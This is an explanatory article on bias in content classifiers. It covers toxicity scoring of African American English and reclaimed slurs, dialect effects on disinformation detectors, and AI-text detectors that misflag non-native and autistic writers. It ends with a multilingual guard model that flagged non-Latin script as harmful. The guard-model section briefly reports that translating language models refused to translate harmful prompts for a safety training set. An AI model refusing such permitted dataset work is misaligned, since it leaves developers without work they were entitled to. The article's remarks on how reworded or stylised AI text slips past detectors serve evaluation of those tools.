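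### How dialect becomes a sign of abuse

Sap and colleagues tested pairs of sentences with the same meaning on Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" received a toxicity score of 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", a neutral sentence in AAE, received 95%. The crowd workers who labelled Perspective's training data saw the text without any information about its author or setting.

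A worker who does not know the dialect may take "his ass" for an insult and label the sentence toxic. The classifier is trained on the sentence and the label, but not the worker's reason, and it gives more weight to any word that is more common in sentences labeled toxic than in those labeled harmless. That includes the misread phrase and can include slang and spellings that tend to appear with it. A new post with the same spellings and no insult then gets a higher score, and several such features can push it over the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suspected that innocuous features of AAE had gained weight in this way, but they did not examine which features their classifiers used.

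If workers mislabel tweets because they lack context, giving them some context should change the labels. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the tweets. A second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was prompted to consider the author's likely race directly. The workers judged whether each tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them.

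| AAE tweets: share of "yes" answers | Text only | Dialect shown | Race suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The experiment is good evidence that the labels depended on information the workers normally lacked. It doesn't establish that the new labels were more accurate, because there was no independent standard to compare them with. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that information about a text's author can reinforce annotators' biases instead of suppressing them.

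This remedy deliberately gives annotators a group marker, which should be irrelevant to most messages. Reclaimed slurs, which a community has turned from insults into terms of pride or affection, are harder to judge because the same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from an outsider. Dialect is only a clue to the speaker's identity, and outsiders can imitate it. Davidson and colleagues asked what a platform should do when a white user applies the "-a" form of the n-word to a Black user, but did not offer a rule.

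*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that classifiers can learn a link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. The 2017 Davidson dataset shows how this could happen. Its creators searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech lexicon, some of which are common in AAE, so they collected a disproportionate amount of the dialect. Only 17% of the tweets were labeled neither hateful nor offensive. The training data therefore contained plenty of AAE but few harmless examples of any kind. The 2020 paper proposes adversarial training, in which the classifier learns to detect abuse while a second objective discourages it from using signs of dialect.

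Annotators' prejudice appears to explain only a small part of over-flagging. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Screening out prejudiced annotators might therefore help a little, but much of the over-flagging would probably remain.

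### The same word with different purposes

The clearest test of a classifier is a counterfactual pair that uses the same word for different purposes. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite by Röttger and colleagues, contains many such cases. One hateful example contains the phrase "only natural for a queer like you", while a harmless one reads "We fought hard for queer rights."

Sabadin and colleagues recount the original HateCheck results for English, which covered two fine-tuned language models and two commercial moderation services. These systems wrongly labeled about 60% to 82% of the harmless reclaimed-slur cases as hateful, and the commercial services did worst. All four systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they had evidently learned that swear words can be harmless but not that reclaimed slurs can be. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains many examples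 of swearing for emphasis and few of slurs used in solidarity. That would explain the difference, although the test does not examine the training data.

Toxicity classifiers can also misjudge the playful insults, known in linguistics as mock impoliteness, that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Perspective's scores did not account for the other meanings that often-offensive words can have in LGBTQ speech.

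The comparison shows that a platform that ranked accounts by toxicity score would have put some drag queens ahead of white nationalists for review. It does not measure how many hateful posts Perspective missed, because a white nationalist's account can have a low average score when most of its tweets are about other things.

### Hostility without offensive words

A classifier that relies on vocabulary is also likely to miss hostility in polite or coded language, often called implicit hate. Five of the 15 posts in Sap and colleagues' study of annotators had anti-Black content but no slurs or swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Most annotators saw the hostility. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, white annotators rated these posts 3.59 on average and Black annotators rated them 3.85.

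Beliefs mattered much more here than they did for AAE. People with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate the posts as racist, and the correlation of −0.574 accounts for about a third of the variation. If many of a dataset's annotators hold such beliefs, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to allow this kind of content.

The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of 113 anti-Black posts, some of which contained vulgar words. The correlation with racism ratings was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues called this analysis a pilot. Both correlations are low, so Perspective's scores were a poor guide to how racist either group found a post.

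Actual miss rates are available for the 2019 classifiers. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the smaller dataset classed as harmless 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that workers had labelled offensive or hateful, but only 1.1% of the AAE tweets with those labels. For the larger dataset the figures were 30.5% and 4.2%, although these include spam. Both classifiers were about seven times as likely to miss a tweet with a negative label if it was in white-aligned English.

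These rates cover every kind of offensive tweet, not just implicit hate, and they are only as accurate as the labels. If many of the "offensive" AAE tweets were really harmless, the 1.1% reflects how reliably the classifier repeated the workers' mistakes more than how well it caught abuse. If workers overlooked polite hostility in white-aligned English, the true miss rate there is above 7.9%. The higher miss rate for white-aligned English still matters for security, because it helps abusive authors who already write that way and gives adaptive attackers a reason to do so.

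### Language models and reclaimed slurs

So far, newer systems have shifted these errors more than removed them. With Perspective being retired, platforms are turning to large language models, which are trained on far more text and can follow a written policy. But USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes early research by Rebecca Dorn and Lee Kezar in which language models routinely mislabelled queer and non-binary people's speech as harmful, particularly when it contained reclaimed slurs.

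Chance and Chang (2026) ran a broader audit in *Policy Over Purpose*, using 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a homophobic slur and a sexist one. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. They tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on the WildChat conversations) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective for comparison.

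The audit measured agreement with the community's majority view by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over all three slurs, the scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. They were highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best reached 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Perspective was among the weaker systems, which suggests some progress, but WildGuard did worse and flagged every reclaimed post.

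Errors also went in the other direction. Omni-Moderation gave hate scores close to zero to many derogatory posts containing slurs, especially those with the sexist slur.

The most informative test used ShieldGemma, a Google model that estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score, which combines how many reclaimed posts a system finds with how often it is right when it labels a post reclaimed, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the average violation probability fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The added statement therefore worked much like raising the threshold for flagging posts. It protected more reclaimed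 speech because most of the posts were reclaimed, but it also made the model less likely to flag abuse.

The low agreement partly reflects the design of the audit. The community annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the models this. A second prompt added that assumption and definitions, which improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but lowered those of Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model. Missing information about the speaker therefore explains only part of the low agreement. The audit also had to convert different kinds of output into one pair of labels, and WildGuard's designers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The models date from around 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

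### Fifty English dialects

While tests with reclaimed slurs cover only a few words, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grammar in *DIA-HARM*, though on detecting disinformation rather than toxicity. They took true and false items from nine existing datasets and used linguistic rules to rewrite them in 50 English dialects, including varieties of AAE, Jamaican, Nigerian and Indian English, which produced about 195,000 examples. The rewriting was meant to keep each claim the same, so a change in a detector's verdict suggests that the dialect caused it. The 16 detectors included older neural networks, fine-tuned language models and general chat models without special training.

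On average, most of the fine-tuned detectors did only slightly worse on dialect. After training only on standard American English, they typically lost 1.4 to 3.6 points of F1 on human-written dialect items and little or nothing on AI-generated ones. The best fine-tuned models still scored about 97%, while the best chat model, Mistral-7B, scored 78.3%. The chat models had at most eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about larger ones.

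The type of error depended on the training data:

| Training data | Test items | Main effect of dialect | Change in that error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Human-written | More misses in 33 of 50 dialects | +1.4 points |
| Standard English | Human-written and AI-generated | More misses | +5.1 points |
| Dialects only | All 50 dialects | More false positives in 43 of 50 | +4.7 points |
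| Standard English and dialects | All 50 dialects | More false positives in all 50 | +11.3 points |

Two detectors, RoBERTa and XLM-R, caused most of the 5.1-point rise in misses, and an older network called dEFEND caused much of the 11.3-point rise in false positives. Training on dialects also raised RoBERTa's F1 from 87.3% to 97.1%. But an operator who looked only at F1 could overlook that a detector had gone from missing disinformation in a dialect to flagging its speakers' true statements.

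Adjusting the threshold would not undo most of the damage. Lucas and colleagues examined about 31,000 errors caused by changing the dialect and found 6.5 false positives for every miss. In 81.4% of the false positives, the detector's confidence was above 0.95. A threshold high enough to clear those posts would also let through much disinformation. The researchers concluded that the detectors had learned to treat features of dialect as evidence of falsehood, the same kind of fault the 2019 studies found in toxicity classifiers.

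*DIA-HARM* tests disinformation rather than abuse, and its main results combine many dialects, so it cannot show whether the penalty on AAE has shrunk since 2019. It also uses rules to generate its dialect examples, because no dataset of disinformation originally written in these dialects exists. Lucas and colleagues consider their results a lower bound because natural dialect also differs in vocabulary and style. That is plausible, but rules can also put more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would, which would make the penalty look larger than it is.

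## AI-text detectors and non-native writers

AI-text detectors are monitors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools, universities and publishers use them to look for undisclosed AI use. In a widely reported 2023 study, detectors wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by Chinese learners of English but almost none of a set by American schoolchildren. Biased labels, a leading suspected cause of bias in toxicity data, are an unlikely cause here because the label records where a text came from, not an annotator's opinion of it. The study's explanation was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. In tests published in 2026, this explanation did not hold for every language or group, and detectors gave very different results for the same human writing. The best commercial detector in these tests almost never flagged human web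 pages, but it missed a good deal of AI text in languages other than English.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises how predictable a text is to the model. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, work with its logarithm, which they call entropy. For a text of N tokens, d₁ to d_N, the two are

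entropy = −(1/N) Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = e^entropy

If the model gave each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Language models generate text by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability, so their text tends to have low perplexity. In the Czech data that Al Ali and colleagues used for training, human texts had an average entropy of 3.30 (a perplexity of about 27), and matching texts by GPT-4o had an average of 2.14 (a perplexity of about 8.5). The simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

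Plain vocabulary also lowers perplexity. A model gives "difficult" a higher probability than "gruelling" after "The exam was", and a writer who knows fewer words chooses the common one more often. A learner's honest essay can therefore fall below the threshold, with limited vocabulary acting as a group marker.

### Seven detectors and 91 essays

Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English exam, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the average false-positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones. The best detector flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that the worst flagged nearly 98%. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays, which had low perplexity.

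The two groups of writers differed in age, task and topic as well as in first language, so the comparison alone can't show that wording was responsible. A second experiment gave better evidence because it changed the essays' wording but kept their topics and arguments. When Liang and colleagues enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When the team simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

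The same result helps cheats who write fluently. A detector that relies on predictability will tend to clear AI text that someone with a wide vocabulary has reworked, while still flagging learners who wrote every word themselves. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors on 258 English texts that people had written with current language models, with a median of 77% of the tokens coming from the AI. Binoculars, which is based on perplexity, flagged 34.1%. An open model from the company Pangram, trained on labelled examples that included AI-edited text, flagged 94.2%. The comparison does not separate fluent writers from others, but it suggests that detectors based on perplexity are particularly weak on text of mixed authorship.

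Watermarking would avoid the problem. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output, and *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the test for it has the same false-positive rate whatever the style of the human text. But this detection works only if the model's developer adds a watermark. OpenAI has held back from releasing a watermarking tool, partly out of concern that it would stigmatise AI use among non-native speakers who rely on AI to improve their writing.

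### Where perplexity fails as an explanation

Al Ali and colleagues asked whether the perplexity gap also exists in Czech. They compared 450 essays by learners who had studied the language for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by native-speaking school pupils. The gap was reversed, with an average entropy of 3.48 for the learners' essays and 3.19 for the pupils' (perplexities of about 32 and 24). When they applied the same method to the 2023 English essays, they found the original gap, with perplexities of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

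Their explanation is that a limited vocabulary makes learners' text more predictable, while misspelt words and wrong endings make it less so. Czech has many more word endings than English, which gives learners more chances to make mistakes, and in these essays the mistakes affected predictability more than the limited vocabulary did. Entropy was also lower among more advanced learners, which fits this explanation.

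The researchers then tested three types of detector on Czech essays: a classifier that counts words, a fine-tuned language model, and a commercial product called Plagramme. They built the first two themselves.

| False-positive rate | Learners | Native pupils | Proficient non-native writers | Native pupils aged 16 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 8.7% | 6.2% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
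| Fine-tuned language model | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

No detector consistently flagged non-native writers more often than native ones. The only statistically significant difference in the table is that the fine-tuned model flagged native pupils more often than learners. But the two advanced groups had only 29 essays each, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap between them. A detector that flags two thirds of advanced students' essays is also unusable for both native and non-native writers.

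A test of this kind can easily go wrong. An unusual space character in the pupils' files made an earlier version of the fine-tuned model look clearly biased against the learners. The model flagged 47.6% of the learners' essays but only 28.4% of the pupils', apparently because it treated the character as a sign of human writing. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary space, the pupils' rate rose to 57.6%.

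Autistic people have also reported that detectors flag their writing, which some describe as formulaic. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar kinds of post. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It was more likely to flag shorter posts, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 longer posts, each cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

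The second difference amounts to five extra flags per thousand posts. After adjusting for features such as sentence length and perplexity, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for posts from the autism forums. Perplexity can't be the reason, because it was about equal in the two groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism forums. The study could not verify who was autistic, so the measured gap is probably too small. It also included posts from after 2020, some of which may have been AI-written. Since it used a single detector from 2019, it is weak evidence about the detectors schools use now.

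### Thirteen detectors on the same manuscripts

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on two versions of the same documents instead of comparing different groups of writers. One version was the original by a non-native writer of English, and the other was the same text after a native-speaking editor had corrected it. The 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, came from Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. The table covers the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treated as free of AI text.

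| Type of detector | Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple token statistics | Four detectors | 99.6% to 100% | 99.7% to 100% |
| Comparisons based on a language model's probabilities | Binoculars, DetectLLM-LRR, BiScope, DiVeye | 0.1% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 1.3% |
| | LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Classifiers trained on labelled text | MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
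| | RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| | OpenAI's 2019 detector | 92.7% | 94.4% |

(Another table in the paper gives different rates for some detectors, including 88.3% for RADAR before editing, and does not explain why.)

Editing by a native speaker reduced MAGE's flag rate for non-native writers by 13 percentage points, and heavier editing lowered its scores further. The same edits raised the flag rates of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ by five to seven points, perhaps because a corrected text is more predictable. This increase suggests that these two detectors do not simply penalise non-native English. Paying for editing may therefore make a non-native author more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector.

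The kind of text matters at least as much. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts but more than 90% of these manuscripts. The Czech word-counting classifier flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT, about nine times its rate for learners' essays. In formal academic prose, honest writers of any first language share a style with language models.

The rates near 100% may not be the best these methods can do, because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from zero to one and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. An operator would notice that a detector was flagging everything and raise its threshold. The rates near zero also call for caution, because the study included no AI-written texts for comparison and so could not measure how much AI writing each detector misses. It also had no group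 of native writers, so it shows that style affects the verdict but not that non-native writers fare worse.

### The dispute over commercial detectors

Schools also pay for commercial products such as Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram, and the current dispute is mostly about these. The computer scientist Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, argues that the charge of bias is out of date. He was responding to claims that detectors are racist, which spread online after a series of authors of colour were accused of using AI. In his view the 2023 finding may have been true at the time, before Pangram and GPTZero existed, but to repeat it in 2026 is "ludicrous". (GPTZero did exist, and was one of the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested.)

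Chakrabarty cites a Bloomberg report on an audit that rated Pangram among the most reliable detectors. In his own checks, Pangram classed two stories that a Zimbabwean author had published in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, as fully human. He reasons that a racist detector would flag most African books. That test is too strict, because a detector can wrongly flag one group more often than others and still pass most of that group's honest work. A few published works are too small a sample to show a modest difference in rates, and skilled authors who have written in English for years don't represent students sitting a language exam.

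The evidence for racial bias is also weak. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. But the survey measured accusations, which teachers can make without using a detector.

Visokay and colleagues provide better support for Chakrabarty. To estimate how much of the web is AI-written, they ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on web pages, including 20,100 from 2019 to 2021, when AI text was rare. It flagged two of those 20,100. They sorted the pages by language, not by the author's background, so the test does not directly compare groups of writers. But with so few pages flagged, a large gap is unlikely on material of this kind. Even if non-native writers had produced only 1% of the pages, and both flagged pages were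 theirs, the false-positive rate for them would be only about 1%.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT, which are closer to what a teacher would check. Both had very low false-positive rates when the researchers counted only verdicts that a whole essay was AI-written. The rates were much higher when they also counted verdicts of "mixed" authorship, and for GPTZero the increase was about tenfold when they accepted less confident verdicts as well. A school can therefore lose much of a detector's accuracy by treating mixed or less confident verdicts as flags.

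The strongest reply to Chakrabarty comes from tests on essays by English learners. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the original 2023 essays, and it flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much better than the 61.3% average of 2023, but it still means that 21 of 91 students' essays were wrongly flagged. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else about the essays must have caused the difference. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors for Russian text, cites research by Stowe and colleagues (2026) in which learners' essays were labeled as AI-written more often across sixteen systems.

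Commercial detectors differ greatly, so these results are compatible with the low rate for Pangram 4. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* also summarises a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, who tested four detectors on 1,992 excerpts from six everyday genres. Open systems mistook up to 78% of human text for AI text. Only one commercial system could still detect AI text effectively when the false-positive rate was capped at 0.5%. Turnitin has reported that its detector treats native and non-native writers differently only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, but this is the company's account of its own product.

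The claim that all detectors are biased is therefore out of date. Pangram is probably not biased on ordinary web pages, but some products that a school might buy still are. A direct test of Pangram would use essays that learners and native speakers wrote for the same assignment before ChatGPT.

### Misses in other languages

A stricter threshold prevents false accusations, but it also lets most AI text through unless the detector separates human and AI text well in the language being checked.

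In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) measured this trade-off in Kazakh. He collected pre-ChatGPT human passages from encyclopedias, news, websites and student essays, and AI passages from nine generators. He tested five popular public detectors trained on English, along with methods adapted to Kazakh. The rates below are based on 1,530 human test passages and 1,274 AI test passages from four generators. The classifier in the last two rows was trained on other passages from the same four generators.

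| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text caught |
|---|---|---|
| TMR (English-trained) | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib (English-trained) | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot (English-trained) | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector (English-trained) | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 (English-trained) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars with a multilingual model, strict threshold | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on Kazakh, default threshold | 7.6% | 100.0% |
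| Classifier trained on Kazakh, strict threshold | 0.8% | 98.8% |

TMR was more likely to flag a human passage than an AI one. If 5% of submissions were AI-written, 93% of the submissions Fakespot flagged would be human-written. Ozaman then reset the English-trained detectors' thresholds to flag about 1% of human text, but this left them almost unable to detect AI text, with none catching more than 1.3% of it.

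Ozaman, a native Kazakh speaker, checked a sample of 52 human passages and accepted only 33. Five of the others read like machine translation, so some of the false positives may have been partly right. But TMR flagged 28 of the 33 passages he accepted and Fakespot flagged nine, so bad data does not explain the high false-positive rates. The study also concerns text in Kazakh, most of it presumably by native speakers, rather than English text by Kazakh speakers.

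Ozaman did not test commercial detectors. Turnitin returns no report on Kazakh text, so it produces no false positives but also detects no cheating. Pangram and GPTZero do not list Kazakh as a supported language. Another vendor, whose product Kazakh universities use, advertises a false-positive rate of 1%.

Pangram 4 shows a milder form of the problem. It caught 70.8% of the AI text on a benchmark covering eight languages other than English. Figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that it caught about 87% on a separate English benchmark. The two benchmarks contain different kinds of text, so language may not explain the whole difference, and the non-English texts came from models of around 2023. On the same non-English texts, Pangram's open model caught only 36.3% and Binoculars only 15.1%.

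The study did not compare Pangram 4 with an earlier version, so it cannot show that misses have replaced false accusations. The open Pangram model makes both errors. Visokay and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of human text on benchmarks, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These flags tended to cluster on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered many of them.

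Detectors' miss rates can also differ between groups who write in the same language. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark that covers traits such as dialect, age and disability, found that four open-source detectors were especially likely to miss AI text in the styles of under-represented groups. A cheat who asked for text in one of those styles would have a better chance of evading detection.

Training on the right language helps, but only for AI text that resembles the training examples. Ozaman's Kazakh classifier caught 98.8% of the text from generators it had learned from. At the same strict threshold, it caught only 47.1% and 62.7% of the text from two models built specifically for Kazakh. Adding text from those models to the training data raised both figures to between 76% and 80%, but at the default threshold the new classifier flagged 82.2% of 50-word human excerpts. The two Kazakh models tend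 to write short passages, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat short texts as AI-written.

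## A guard model that treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm

The guard model HaloGuard 1.0 checks prompts before they reach a language model. An early version flagged harmless sentences because they were in a non-Latin script. Its developers at Astroware had translated only the harmful training examples into other languages, so they then translated the harmless ones too. In the developers' own tests, the final model flags harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic about as often as English ones, but it still flags about two thirds of harmless prompts in two other language groups. The tests do not show how much the balanced translation helped.

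### How the training data taught the wrong lesson

Astroware's first guard model was trained only on English, and it missed harmful prompts much more often when they were translated. The company's technical report of July 2026 gives no figures for this. The developers then translated the harmful examples so that the guard would detect them in other languages. The new guard rated some harmless sentences as almost certainly unsafe, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

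A hypothetical dataset shows why. It starts with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts in English. The developers can translate only the harmful prompts into Chinese, translate both sets, or translate neither.

| What the developers translate | Script | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Latin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| | Chinese | 0 | 0 | No examples |
| Harmful prompts only | Latin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
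| | Chinese | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Both | Latin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| | Chinese | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

When the developers translate only the harmful prompts into Chinese, the rule "Chinese script means harm" is never wrong on the training data. It is also easy to learn because every Chinese character is a cue for it, while the evidence of harm may be in only a few words.

Chinese script appears in half of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is infinite, and innocent content cannot outweigh it. Translating both sets makes the ratio 1, so the model has to use the content to tell the prompts apart.

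Test data with the same imbalance would hide the fault. If the test contained no harmless Chinese prompts, a guard that flagged everything in Chinese would get a perfect score on that language.

### Translating both sides

The developers began the repair in English, using language models to write counterfactual pairs for each narrow type of harm. In each pair, a harmful prompt and a harmless one share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the arson category, both kinds of prompt use terms such as "accelerant" and "ignition point", but the harmless ones are about subjects such as fire investigation, so the terms no longer predict the label. The developers also added everyday prompts, on subjects such as cooking and homework, so that the guard would not treat anything unfamiliar as suspicious. Of the 1.26 million examples in the final dataset, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close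 to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday prompts.

Language models then translated the harmful prompts and their counterparts together into 46 languages. Such models tend to turn slang and terse requests into polished prose, which could give the guard another accidental clue. The developers had the translating model first identify each prompt's register and tone, then keep them in the translation.

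Translation could also upset the balance between harmful and harmless examples, because the translating models sometimes refused to translate harmful prompts. Refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language and left the harmless ones in place. One refusal in Swahili entered the dataset as a harmless example. The developers then added a filter that recognises refusals by their meaning in any language.

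A second model checked whether each harmful prompt was still harmful in translation. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the data for these languages went through fewer checks than the rest.

Astroware says the ratio of harmful to safe prompts is roughly one to one within each language, but in its own breakdown of the released data, harmful prompts make up 45% of the English examples and only 25% to 36% of those in the other language groups. If the guard still used script as a clue, these proportions would push it towards calling non-English prompts safe.

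The developers took two further steps to stop the guard from succeeding for the wrong reasons. They kept all versions of an idea, including the harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and every translation, together in the training, evaluation or test data. Otherwise the guard could be trained on an English prompt and tested on its Hindi translation, which it might classify correctly just by recognising the topic. They also applied the same disguises, such as role-play and unusual formatting, to harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise carries no information about the label, just as script carries none when both kinds of prompt are translated. However, they did not translate the role-play versions, and the only disguises they applied to translated prompts were changes of format and encoding.

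### Results by language

On seven English benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model (0.8 billion parameters) has an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. For the larger model (4 billion parameters), the technical report gives 3.5% and 9.6% in one place and 4.7% and 7.7% in another. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the documentation for the smaller model, states that one threshold applies to every category of harm.

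The developers also published results by language group:

| Language group | Smaller model: false positives | Smaller model: misses | Larger model: false positives | Larger model: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
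| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

On the multilingual test, the smaller model's false-positive rate for English is 22.1%, almost the same as for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts, so non-Latin script alone no longer seems to raise the rate. The developers conclude that the repair was only partial because the rates in other languages are several times the 4.3% for English, but that English figure comes from different benchmarks. They did not publish scores for everyday sentences like the one about the weather, so the original fault could remain there.

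The two worst groups probably consist of one language each. Astroware says these results come from an internal test and agree with PolyGuardPrompts, an outside benchmark in 17 languages. But for both models, weighting each group's figures by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts reproduces the overall false-positive rate and F1 score, which suggests that the two tests are the same. The benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi, and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai. If the two tests are the same, there are no results for the other seven Indic languages and five Southeast Asian languages in the training data. The table includes no African languages, although the developers trained the guard on seven.

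For the Indic group, a flag from the smaller guard model is weak evidence that a prompt is harmful. The model flags 94.2% of harmful prompts and 68.5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 4.5 for English. If 1% of Indic prompts were harmful, only about 1.4% of the flagged ones would be.

The cause of the over-flagging remains unknown. The developers blame thin training data, stating that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples. In their own figures, however, the European, Arabic-script and East Asian groups all have smaller shares than these two (28.7% and 30.1%), and much lower false-positive rates. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to cause misses than false flags.

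### What the developers did not isolate

The HaloGuard report does not include an ablation of the language balancing, the usual test in which researchers retrain a model without one change and compare the results. The early guard and the final one differ in many ways, including the counterfactual pairs, the filters and the mix of languages, so any of these could have contributed to the improvement. A direct test would train two otherwise identical guards, one with the harmless translations and one without, and give both the same harmless sentences in every script.

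The closest comparison in the report is about missed harm, which is a different problem. When the developers first merged all the languages without limits, translated harmless prompts made up 65.6% of the data, and the guard began to miss more harmful prompts in English. They then capped the number of translated examples. Developers can therefore add too many harmless translations, although the report does not show how much the misses increased.

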